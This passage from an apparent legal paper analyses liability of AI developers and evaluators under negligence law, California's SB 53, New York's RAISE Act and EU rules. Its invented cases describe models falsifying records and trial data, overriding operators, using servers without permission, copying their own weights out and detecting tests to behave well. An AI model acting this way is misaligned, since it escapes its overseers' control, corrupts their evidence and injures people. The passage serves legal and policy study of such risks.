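Someone injured by a model would probably struggle to rely on the contract between the evaluator and the developer. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected a similar contract claim in the implant case because PIP had hired TÜV to gain access to the market, and because the patients had not relied on TÜV's work when choosing their implants. The court recognised an exception for experts who prepare a report to win someone else's trust. If a developer commissions an evaluation to persuade a hospital to buy its model, and the evaluator knows this,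 the hospital would have a much better claim than a member of the public who had never heard of the evaluator.

A claim based on a statute would be stronger if the law required an independent evaluation and let the evaluator block a release. That evaluator would resemble a notified body, and a German court could conclude that its duties protected the public. An evaluator that a developer invites voluntarily, and that can only offer an opinion, is less like TÜV. A court that followed *Duwbak Linda* might reject both claims, because a widely used model could harm almost anyone.

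An evaluator's liability also depends on the task it took on. In *Meadows*, the UK Supreme Court said that a judge should ask what risk the information "was intended and was reasonably understood to address". It recognised a spectrum between supplying a piece of information and advising on a whole decision. An evaluator that reports only on biological weapons is close to Dr Khan, who had to answer one question. An evaluator that advises a developer on whether a model is safe to release has a much broader task, to which the model's tendency to deceive customers would be relevant.

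Evaluators may notice dangers outside their task. An evaluator running a biology test might, for example, see the model altering the test's records. Under a duty to be alert like TÜV's, the evaluator would have to investigate, because the biology result might be false. But it might not have to warn anyone that the model could also falsify medical research, because the EU court linked TÜV's duty to the requirements TÜV was there to check.

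The implant case also resembles that of models that can tell when someone is testing them. PIP switched to the approved silicone before each announced visit and hid the evidence of what it normally used. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen doubt that an inspector could discover such fraud from announced visits alone. Similarly, an evaluator is not necessarily careless if a model fools it. But developers and evaluators now know that models can recognise tests, so an evaluator that uses only obvious tests and reports a clean result without a warning would be taking a risk.

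De Bruyne argues in *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* that the risk of being sued can help make private ship inspectors' certificates more accurate. The same may be true of AI evaluators, but many are much smaller than the developers they assess, and one large judgment could put them out of business. They might respond by accepting only narrow tasks, which would leave fewer people looking for unexpected failures. Liability seems easier to justify when an evaluator ignores evidence it found than when it misses a fault that was hard to find.

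### Four duties with different purposes

Laws and safety frameworks often list testing, red-teaming, reporting and record-keeping together. But the information each produces prevents harm in a different way, so a court should not assume they all have the same purpose.

| Duty | How the information helps | Harm most clearly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a named danger | The developer learns about the danger and repairs or withholds the model | Harm from that danger |
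| Open-ended red-teaming | The developer learns about failures that nobody had listed | Serious harm from failures that a reasonable search would have found |
| Incident reporting | A regulator or another developer learns about a fault and prevents a repeat | Later harm from the same fault |
| Filing documents | A regulator can check whether the developer is following the rules | Often none that would support a victim's claim |

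If a standard requires red-teaming for unforeseen problems, it would make little sense to excuse a developer because the problem it missed was unforeseen. Cardozo's approach in *De Haen* allows for liability in such a case, since a legislature can have a whole class of hazards in mind.

However, a developer could point out that red-teaming laws may differ in what they leave open. A law might require red-teamers to look for any method of getting weapons instructions out of a model. That law leaves the method open but specifies the harm, so a victim of fraud would gain little from its breach. If the law instead required a search for any behaviour that could seriously injure people, it would leave open both the behaviour and how it causes injury. A court should therefore look at what the law leaves open before deciding that a red-teaming duty covers unexpected harms.

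This distinction would probably decide the invented case of the falsified trial, in which a developer skipped a required red-teaming exercise and its model later altered a drug company's data. If the law required the exercise to cover any behaviour that might injure people, the patients should pass the purpose test, even though the law did not mention medical research. They would probably fail it if the exercise only had to cover weapons.

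The *SAAMCO* counterfactual seems to help the patients because, if the model had been free of dangerous failures, as a clean result might suggest, it would not have changed the data. But the same reasoning would apply to any harm from any failure, however obscure, and red-teamers who find no failures are not promising that none exist. The UK Supreme Court described the counterfactual as useful in only some cases, and a judge should probably set it aside here. A better question is whether a reasonable search would have included tampering with records.

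*Duwbak Linda* gives little support to the developer's other argument, that the drug company and the regulators should have checked the data. The Dutch court excused the inspectors partly because the barge's owner was responsible for its condition. The developer made the faulty model, so it is more like the owner, and the regulators are more like the inspectors. The Bundesgerichtshof also accepted that a manufacturer and an inspector can both be liable for the same injury.

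California now requires reports of some serious incidents, but these usually come too late for the first victims. Failing to report an accident cannot have caused that accident. But suppose the developer in the trial case discovers that its model has falsified data and tells nobody, and the model then does the same at a second drug company. Patients in the second trial could argue that the reporting duty was meant to protect people like them. The developer might answer that the government wanted reports only to monitor the industry. The patients would have a stronger argument if the law required the regulator to pass on warnings.

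A failure to file documents is usually the weakest basis for a claim. The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive used it as an example of a breach that would not help a victim prove what caused a physical injury. A failure to give customers required information can be a stronger basis. If a developer had to tell the drug company that its model sometimes altered data and didn't, the missing warning would be clearly connected to the patients' injuries.

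### Proving that the information would have changed anything

A claimant who passes the purpose test must still prove causation, which is particularly difficult when a duty works by providing information. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which the court found it careless to operate a tugboat without a working radio receiver, even though tugs did not commonly carry one. But a radio helps prevent the loss of cargo only if it picks up a storm warning and the crew then heads for shelter.

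A claim over a skipped AI test depends on whether the test would have found the fault and whether the developer would then have acted on it. Courts usually require proof that causation is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the test would have found the fault, and a 70% chance that the developer would then have stopped the release. The chance of both is 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%, so the victim loses, even though each step alone is more likely than not.

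Small changes to these invented figures can reverse the result.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of preventing the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.60 × 0.70 | 42% |
| The test is better at finding the fault | 0.75 × 0.70 | 52.5% |
| If the developer does not stop the release, there is a 50% chance that it repairs the fault first | 0.60 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50) | 51% |
| A regulator must notice a reported fault, warn a second developer and persuade it to act | 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.70 | 44.8% |

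The third row is important for victims because they can add up all the ways the developer might have prevented the harm, including repairs and restrictions on who could use the model. They do not have to prove that the developer would have cancelled the release. Incident reporting is harder because it depends on more people.

The implant litigation shows how uncertain the first step can be. Ms Schmitt argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. But according to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, PIP had falsified invoices and kept its purchases of industrial silicone out of its records, so TÜV might have found nothing.

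Unlike Ms Schmitt, a victim of an AI model may be able to have an expert run the missing test after the accident, if the developer has kept a copy of the model. If the test found the fault nine times out of ten, the first figure would rise from 60% to 90%, and the total to 63%. The expert would have to use methods available before the release, and a result that weakened the victim's case would be just as informative.

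For the second step, a court could look at how the developer had responded to earlier test results and what it had committed to do in its safety framework. If the developer had promised to stop a release after such a result, it would have to argue that it would have broken its promise. English courts do not let a doctor who failed to see a patient escape liability by saying that she would have treated the patient carelessly anyway. If a court applied the same principle here, it would assume that the developer would have stopped the release, and a 60% chance that the test would have found the fault would be enough for the victim to win.

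Some legal systems can also shift the burden of proof, so that the defendant has to disprove causation. In a dispute about the ship *MSC Giselle*, summarised in the CML CMI Database, a Dutch court said that the breached rule must aim to prevent a specific danger and the victim must show that this danger materialised. A rule requiring a weapons test would easily meet the first condition, but a rule requiring red-teaming might not, because "any serious failure" is hardly a specific danger. An open-ended duty may therefore cover more kinds of harm but give victims less help in proving causation.

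## What the California and New York laws are meant to prevent

California and New York both require large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, but neither state tells developers which tests to run (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Someone who blames an injury on a skipped test will therefore usually have to show that the developer broke its own framework, and a court will have to decide which harms the legislature meant those frameworks to prevent.

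### A company document that the law enforces

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a framework is a set of written procedures for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risks. The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including:

- how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and what it does if the model has them;
- how it uses outside evaluators;
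- how it stops anyone inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- how it manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.

The developer decides what to promise on each subject but must then keep its promises, so the same omission can be unlawful for one company and lawful for another. Suppose one developer promises to check, before a model controls industrial equipment, that operators can shut the model down, while another promises only "appropriate testing". If both skip the shutdown check, the first has clearly violated SB 53, but the second may not have.

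A framework may also contain promises unrelated to catastrophes, such as a promise to check a model for political bias. Because SB 53 defines a framework by its subject matter, a court could treat that promise as ordinary company policy even if it appears in the same document. Breaking it would then be at most evidence of carelessness.

Developers can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it. A company might therefore drop a test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and announce the change weeks later. A victim could argue that the published version stays binding until the company publishes a new one, but SB 53 doesn't settle the point. In an ordinary negligence case, the company would at least have to explain why it dropped the test.

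Victims may struggle to find out about a breach. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from their frameworks, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. But developers must keep the redacted information for five years, and a court could order them to produce it.

### The findings and the definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 opens with sixteen legislative findings. Four of them bear most directly on its protective purpose.

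- In finding (j), the Legislature expressed concern that AI systems could pose catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" if developers do not take reasonable precautions. Its examples are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.
- In finding (l), it concluded that some developers were not reporting enough to ensure transparency and "protection of the public".
- In finding (o), it referred to potential catastrophic risk from frontier models, "which this act aims to address".
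- In finding (p), it stated its intention to create more transparency, "but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

The definition of catastrophic risk has a magnitude threshold. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

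- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Misalignment harms can fall under either of the last two. Evading control is particularly important because the Legislature named the behaviour without specifying how it would hurt people. A model might evade control at a chemical plant, a power station or a bank, and the Legislature did not have to predict which.

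The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

### The case for a narrow reading

A developer would argue that SB 53 is only a transparency law about catastrophes. It is officially named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, finding (o) identifies catastrophic risk as the law's target, and frameworks are by definition about catastrophic risks. A California judge could use finding (o) as Chief Baron Kelly used the preamble about disease in *Gorris v. Scott*.

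The bill's history also helps the developer. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill intended to prevent catastrophic harms. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, calls the new bill "much narrower" and "very light-touch". In response to opponents, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

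The wording of finding (p) can also support the developer. The word "but" seems to separate the transparency that the law creates from the due care that developers must supply themselves. Another provision lets California accept incident reports made under a federal rule instead of its own, but only if that rule is "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". This condition suggests that legislators saw incident reporting mainly as a way to watch for catastrophes.

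The argument that the aim was to prevent catastrophes is stronger than the argument that it was only transparency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described transparency as "the means of ensuring safety and accountability", so even the committee saw safety as part of the aim. If the Legislature had wanted only transparency, it could have required developers to publish their frameworks without requiring them to comply.

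SB 53 already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework. The duty to comply would therefore add little if, as the developer might argue, it were meant only to keep the published frameworks truthful.

Even a pure transparency law would protect some victims. Suppose a developer falsely reports that its model passed the shutdown check it had promised, and a chemical company buys the model because of that report. If workers die when the model fails to shut down, their families can argue that the false report led to the deaths. The law was meant to give people accurate safety information, and the company relied on the false report.

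### The case for a broad reading

A victim would start with finding (j), which mentions malfunctions and loss of control, and then turn to the incidents that developers must report. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
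- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A single injury is enough for the first and third kinds of incident, so the Legislature cared about at least some accidents far below the magnitude threshold. Frameworks must also describe how the developer identifies and responds to these incidents, so the duty to comply with a framework covers smaller accidents too. If a developer promised to suspend a model after any loss of control that injured someone, but left it running until it injured someone else, the second victim would have a strong argument that the promise was meant to prevent that injury.

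The developer's best answer is that a government might want to hear about one death because the same fault could kill hundreds next time. That fits with requiring reports of deception that has not yet harmed anyone. But the Legislature made deception reportable only if it shows an increased catastrophic risk, and it did not attach that condition to injuries from loss of control. If it had wanted reports only as warnings of catastrophe, it could have attached the condition to both.

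SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. This is useful to victims but not decisive, because a court must first identify those purposes.

Whom the law protects should be easier to determine. Finding (l) mentions protection of the public, and the definition of catastrophic risk is not limited to a developer's customers or employees. SB 53 is also explicitly about deaths and injuries, which weakens any comparison a developer could make to the Kansas ordinance in *Shelden*, which the court thought was meant to keep traffic moving and not to protect any individual.

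### What the threshold measures

The magnitude threshold is ambiguous, although it looks like the clearest evidence for the narrow reading. SB 53 defines a catastrophic *risk*, so the threshold applies to what might happen and not necessarily to what did. A fault in a model that runs a chemical plant might threaten hundreds of people but kill only three because the wind was blowing away from the town. Those three deaths would still have resulted from a risk large enough to meet the definition.

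If the threshold applied to actual deaths, liability could depend on luck and the rescuers' skill. Suppose a gas leak would have killed 60 people, but firefighters evacuated 15 of them unharmed. The families of the 45 who died could not rely on the breach, although they could have done so if the evacuation had failed. Legislators are unlikely to have intended this result.

Porat's law on workplace first-aiders protects every employee once a workplace has more than 100. Similarly, the Legislature may have used the figure of 50 to decide which dangers were serious enough to justify a framework, without meaning that smaller accidents from those dangers were unimportant.

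This argument covers only small accidents that could have been much worse, so it would not help someone hurt by a fault that could never have injured more than one or two people. The definition also requires the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident, so a model that injured one person in each of a hundred homes might do as much harm as a catastrophe without meeting the definition.

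A judge might reasonably take a position between the two readings and hold that SB 53 is mainly meant to prevent catastrophes but also protects people from physical injury when a model escapes control or its weights get out. Cardozo likewise found a second purpose for the fence in *De Haen*. This interpretation would still exclude purely financial losses below the threshold. It seems the most natural interpretation of the text as a whole, though the bill's history gives the developer a respectable argument against it.

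### The five cases under SB 53

The table shows how both readings apply to the five invented cases. We assume that each developer had promised the missing test or precaution in its framework, and that keeping the promise would have prevented the harm. For the narrow reading, we use the strictest version of the threshold, which counts only the harm that occurred.

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
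|---|---|---|
| *Fraud*: a skipped weapons test would have exposed a model that lies to insurance customers | Fails, because the test was about weapons and the losses are too small | Uncertain, because the definition mentions theft by false pretence but the skipped test was not about theft |
| *Three deaths*: a model overrides operators at a chemical plant | Fails, because three deaths are too few | Passes, because loss of control caused deaths |
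| *Computing bill*: a model runs $200,000 of unauthorised work on a stranger's servers | Fails, because the loss is too small | Probably fails, because nobody was hurt |
| *Falsified trial*: a model alters drug data and patients are injured | Fails, unless the drug seriously injures more than 50 people and altering the data counts as evading control | Passes if altering the data counts as loss of control |
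| *Leaked weights*: a model copies itself out and the copy disables hospital equipment | Fails, unless the incident seriously injures more than 50 patients | Passes, because the removal of the weights led to injuries |

If the threshold applies to the risk instead of the result, the families of the three dead workers could win even if a court reads the law as meant to prevent only catastrophes. They would need evidence that the accident could have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, which may not be hard to find at a chemical plant.

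The insurance customers have a slightly better case under SB 53 than under a law that mentions only weapons, because the Legislature included "theft by false pretense" among the crimes a model might commit, and selling policies by lying about them might qualify. But the developer broke a promise about weapons, so the customers would have to persuade a court to consider the purposes of the whole Act and not just the purpose of that promise. The court in the *Topore* railway case examined the particular company rule, which suggests this would be difficult. The customers would also have to show that losing money counts as injury to property under section 669.

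The stranger with the computing bill has a similar problem. Using someone's servers without permission might well be a cyberattack, but the bill is tiny compared with $1 billion. The model may also have evaded its user's control, but loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Legislature seems to have left out property damage deliberately, because it included it in SB 53's whistleblower provisions. Those provisions treat unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if it only damages property, whereas developers must report such access only if it kills or injures someone.

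Whether SB 53 covers the falsified trial depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the law does not define. The patients could argue that a model escapes its user's control when it secretly alters the data it was supposed to analyse. The developer could reply that the phrase means people can no longer stop or direct the model, and that the drug company could have switched this one off at any time. The developer's meaning is closer to ordinary usage, but the patients' is plausible, especially if the model hid what it had done.

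The patients hurt by the leaked weights have the second-strongest case, after the workers' families. The argument that security rules are meant only to stop thieves is weaker under SB 53, because the framework has to address both unauthorised transfers by "internal or external parties" and the danger of a model evading oversight. The developer could still argue that a model is not a "party" and that it no longer controlled the copy that attacked the hospital, but this part of the law seems to be about copies running beyond the developer's control.

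### Penalties and private claims

SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing and recover their legal fees, but it does not create a private right of action for people injured by a model. A developer would argue that legislators knew how to authorise private claims and chose not to authorise them for these injuries.

That argument would defeat a claim brought directly under SB 53, but it is weaker against a negligence claim that uses the breach as evidence. The Act reserves only the civil penalty for the Attorney General, and it preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law". Section 669 was already law when the Legislature passed SB 53, and the Legislature did not exempt the new duties from it.

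The clause preserves whatever claim a victim already had, but under the purpose test the judge must still decide whether the harm was one that SB 53 was meant to prevent.

### New York's version

Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after SB 53.

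The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), keeps SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, as well as its requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. But the legislature changed several passages that matter for the purpose test.

| Evidence of purpose | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Findings mention malfunctions and loss of control | Yes | No |
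| Findings identify catastrophic risk as what the law "aims to address" | Yes | No |
| Word joining transparency to due care | "but" | "and" |
| What incident reports help the government to do | Monitor, assess and respond | Monitor |
| Instruction to interpret the law liberally | Yes | No |
| Express statement that the law creates no private right of action | No | Yes |

Some of these changes help victims and others help developers. New York's findings omit California's warning about malfunctions, but this probably matters little because the definition of catastrophic risk still includes evading control. They also omit the phrase from finding (o) that best supports the narrow reading, which hurts developers. The change from "but" to "and" makes due care look more like part of what the legislature wanted, though it is too small a change to rest a case on.

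Another clause helps victims more. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that contained the amendments, lets the state's new AI office consider extra reporting requirements if they would promote "safety and transparency consistent with the underlying purpose" of the Act. A developer would find it hard to argue that transparency was the Act's only purpose when legislators mentioned safety alongside it.

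The Act's history is more helpful to developers. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a copy of the text signed in December, contains a duty to implement appropriate safeguards against "critical harm" and a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of it. The amendments removed both. A developer could argue that New York replaced a law about preventing harm with one about information.

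But the amendments also widened the law. They lowered the threshold from 100 or more deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and made evading control a separate route to catastrophe. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) emphasizes transparency and reporting, while Wiley, another law firm, describes the Act as preventing developers from contributing to catastrophic risks or critical safety incidents. Under Wiley's description, the Act's purpose would include preventing smaller accidents, because a loss of control that injures one person is a critical safety incident.

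New York courts generally treat breaching a state statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence per se, but breaching a local ordinance as only some evidence of negligence, a distinction the New York Court of Appeals restated in *Elliott v. City of New York* (2001). A victim would have to show that complying with a framework is a specific duty, which is easier if the framework contains a definite promise, such as a shutdown check. The courts also usually treat breaching a state agency's regulation as only evidence of negligence, so any rules the new office adopts may carry less weight in court than the Act itself.

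The developer would add that the Act does not "establish, authorize or create" a private right of action, and could argue that negligence per se would let victims enforce the Act anyway. Victims could answer that they are suing for negligence, and that the Act preserves existing rights and remedies in almost the same words as SB 53. The developer's argument is stronger in New York than in California because New York's legislature expressly addressed private claims. But the clause does not prevent an ordinary negligence claim or stop a jury from hearing about the breach as evidence.

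The five cases should otherwise have much the same outcomes as in California. The chemical workers' families and the hospital patients have the strongest claims, and the stranger with the computing bill has one of the weakest.

### The rule New York dropped

The RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 also had a rule about harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor", meaning someone who uses a model to hurt others. Such harm counted as the result of the developer's activities only if three conditions held:

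- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety procedures.

The second condition was hard to meet. If a hundred million people use a model and one of them uses it to attack a city, the attack may have been foreseeable without being a probable consequence of releasing the model. An earlier draft in the New York State Senate had required only that the developer's activities make it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict the harm.

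Gluck notes that the final law omits the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" language. The test is instead whether the developer's activities would "materially contribute" to the harm, as in SB 53. This should make it easier to bring misuse within the definition of catastrophic risk. But the change is weak evidence that legislators wanted developers to pay more often, because they replaced the whole definition with California's and may not have considered this wording separately.

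The old rule would have mattered less for misalignment, since no human chooses the harm when a model disables a hospital's equipment on its own. The parties might have disputed how it applied to the falsified trial, where the drug company and the regulators made decisions between the model's misconduct and the patients' injuries. Under the final Act, a developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible. The Act does not specify when that argument should succeed, so courts must apply ordinary tort law.

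### Federal bills and preemption

Congress could change this by imposing its own safety duties or by overriding the states' laws (preemption). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, but none had become law.

The July 22 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) uses the same computing threshold as the two states to define a frontier model. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that text, the bill covers four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, a model's deception of its own developer, and loss of control. Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone.

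A victim might argue that the wider federal definition shows a wider purpose, which could help the stranger with the computing bill. But a duty to report incidents before anyone is hurt could also be meant to give early warning of catastrophes. The commentary supports that interpretation by concluding that the government would learn a great deal but could act only on large events. Trahan has since revised the federal bill, so its final purpose may differ.

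The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A victim could easily prove that a developer had released a model without approval, but might struggle to show that the missing approval caused the injury. The lack of a permit did not make the defendant liable in the California case about burning weeds, and a court might similarly ask whether a review would have revealed the fault. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead make developers directly liable for some unintended actions by their models.

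None of these bills is good evidence of what California or New York intended, because different legislators wrote them later. If Congress passed one, its duties could become a new basis for negligence claims, and courts would have to examine its findings and definitions in the same way.

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that sought ways to displace state AI laws. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) reports that the final order left out a draft's criticism of SB 53. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, but Cooley advised developers that both states' laws remained in force until Congress or the courts acted. Congress had not acted by early December, and Transformer reports that none of the three major proposals would override stronger state laws.

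A different federal bill could still prevent a victim from using a breach of SB 53 to raise the presumption of negligence, because SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Whether the victim could still bring an ordinary negligence claim would depend on whether Congress had displaced judge-made liability rules as well as the states' AI statutes.

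## What the European rules are meant to prevent

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), contains its own version of the purpose test. Article 10 requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered". The directive covers products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so courts have not yet been able to apply it. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

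Manufacturers can be liable under the new directive even if they were careful. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024) reproduces the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. According to the recitals, software is a product even if customers only reach it over the internet, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers.

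The purpose test decides only whether the victim gets a presumption. Someone who fails it can still prove the defect in another way.

### Proving that a model was defective

Suppose a law requires AI models that control machinery to obey a stop command, and a model that ignores such a command injures a worker. The court would presume that the model was defective, because the requirement was plainly meant to prevent such injuries. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption with evidence that the model was safe, but this seems unlikely to succeed here, since a product without the safety that the law requires is defective by definition. Rebuttal would be easier if the broken requirement concerned the model's records rather than its behaviour.

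A victim can also obtain a presumption in ways that have nothing to do with a rule's purpose.

- *Withheld evidence.* The court presumes a defect if the victim has a plausible claim and the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- *Obvious malfunction.* The court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.
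- *Excessive difficulty.* If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, the victim only has to show that one is likely. The recitals add that someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how it works.

The malfunction presumption could be very useful to victims of misalignment. A model that overrides its operators has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way, even if no law required anyone to test for that behavior. But a model that secretly alters data may appear to be working properly.

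The directive also makes causation easier to prove. In the earlier negligence example, the victim lost because there was only a 42% chance that the skipped test would have prevented the harm. The directive makes this calculation unnecessary, because the victim has to connect the injury to the model's defect, not to the skipped test.

Even that connection may be presumed if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". This again requires matching the harm to the wrong, and again it is unclear how broadly to describe each. Under the recitals, courts should rely mainly on similar cases. Many exist for overheating batteries but very few for misaligned models, so victims may need to rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty, which can also cover causation.

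### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Article 11 gives manufacturers a defence if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. This means the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. If it skipped an established test that would have revealed the defect, the defence should fail.

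The defence is more promising for a developer whose model behaved well in every available test because it detected that it was being tested. But under the recitals, the relevant period is the whole time the manufacturer controls the product, and a developer that can still update its model remains in control of it. Reports of bad behaviour after release could therefore defeat the defence. A separate defence covers defects that arose after the product went on sale, but not those that come from software within the manufacturer's control.

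The recitals also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. A recital cannot override an article, so the defence remains available for AI even though this wording seems to abolish it. Courts can reconcile the recital with the article by distinguishing behaviour that the developer did not expect from behaviour that nobody could have discovered.

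### Which losses count

The directive compensates only natural persons, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property that people use only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data, unless people use the data for work.

Victims can also recover financial losses that result from such damage, including medical bills and lost income. These rules do not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone, although national law may allow a claim for them. So a person may have a claim under these rules if a model deletes their family photographs, but not if it spends their savings, even if a safety rule was clearly meant to protect people's savings.

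### Whether the AI Act contains product safety requirements

A victim who wants the presumption for a broken safety rule has to find a mandatory requirement that the product did not meet. For frontier models, the obvious place to look is the AI Act. The European Union's *Article 55*, the provision of the Act on general-purpose models with systemic risk, requires their providers to:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, which is a form of red-teaming;
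- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

According to Cooley, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. An amendment published in July 2026 delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, someone injured by a frontier model will have few AI-specific requirements to rely on apart from Article 55.

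It is uncertain whether Article 55 contains product safety requirements. The German legal scholar Sierek, in *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis?*, describes the AI Act as essentially product safety law. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, a blog article on German law, applies that description even to general-purpose model providers' copyright duties. But in one of the Act's recitals, the European Union calls it "complementary" to existing law on product safety and other subjects. That may mean that the Act is a different kind of law, or only that it adds to the existing rules. Either way, the same recital preserves victims' rights to compensation under product liability law.

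The wording of the directive gives a developer a better argument. The presumption applies if "the product does not comply" with a safety requirement, but Article 55 imposes duties on providers and does not specify what properties a model must have. A developer that skips an evaluation has broken the law, yet its model may be no different from one that passed. The victim could answer that Article 55 also requires the provider to mitigate systemic risks, and that a model released with a serious unmitigated risk does not comply.

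The recitals give the victim some help, because they apply the presumption to a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation, although a missing log rarely injures anyone. The EU therefore did not intend to limit the presumption to features that directly prevent accidents. But an evaluation is something the developer does to the product, not a part of it as a log is. The presumption therefore seems most likely to apply when a developer fails to repair or secure a model, and less likely when it only skips a test. It is very unlikely to apply to a late incident report.

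The Act also distinguishes between a model and an AI system that uses it, such as a chatbot or a factory controller. Article 55 regulates the model. If another company builds the model into its own system, the model's developer may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, and the victim can sue both companies. A breach of Article 55 might then support a presumption that the model was defective, but the victim would still need to show that the defect caused the injury.

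### What the AI Act's duties are for

If Article 55 does contain product safety requirements, a court must decide which damage they are "intended to protect against". Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) aims to ensure a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, improve the internal market, promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and support innovation. A developer could emphasise the economic aims but would struggle to argue that they are the only ones. Laws that harmonise a market often protect people as well, as the directive on medical devices in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* did.

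Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more specifically. The risk must come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can result from how widely the models are used, or from actual or foreseeable harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to society in general. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example through the many businesses that build products on the same model.

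Unlike the definition in SB 53, this one sets no minimum amount of harm. The risk must be able to spread "at scale", but the harm need not have spread already. A developer would argue that "at scale" has the same effect as a minimum, since one accident at one chemical plant is not a risk to society. But if the same model controls equipment at hundreds of plants, a tendency to override operators is a systemic risk even if the first accident kills only three people. A fault that exists only because one company set up the model badly would be harder to fit within the definition.

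The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in much of what Article 55 leaves open. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to always consider four specified risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also compile a wider list of risks the particular model could pose, using information about similar models, incidents and near misses, and decide which are systemic.

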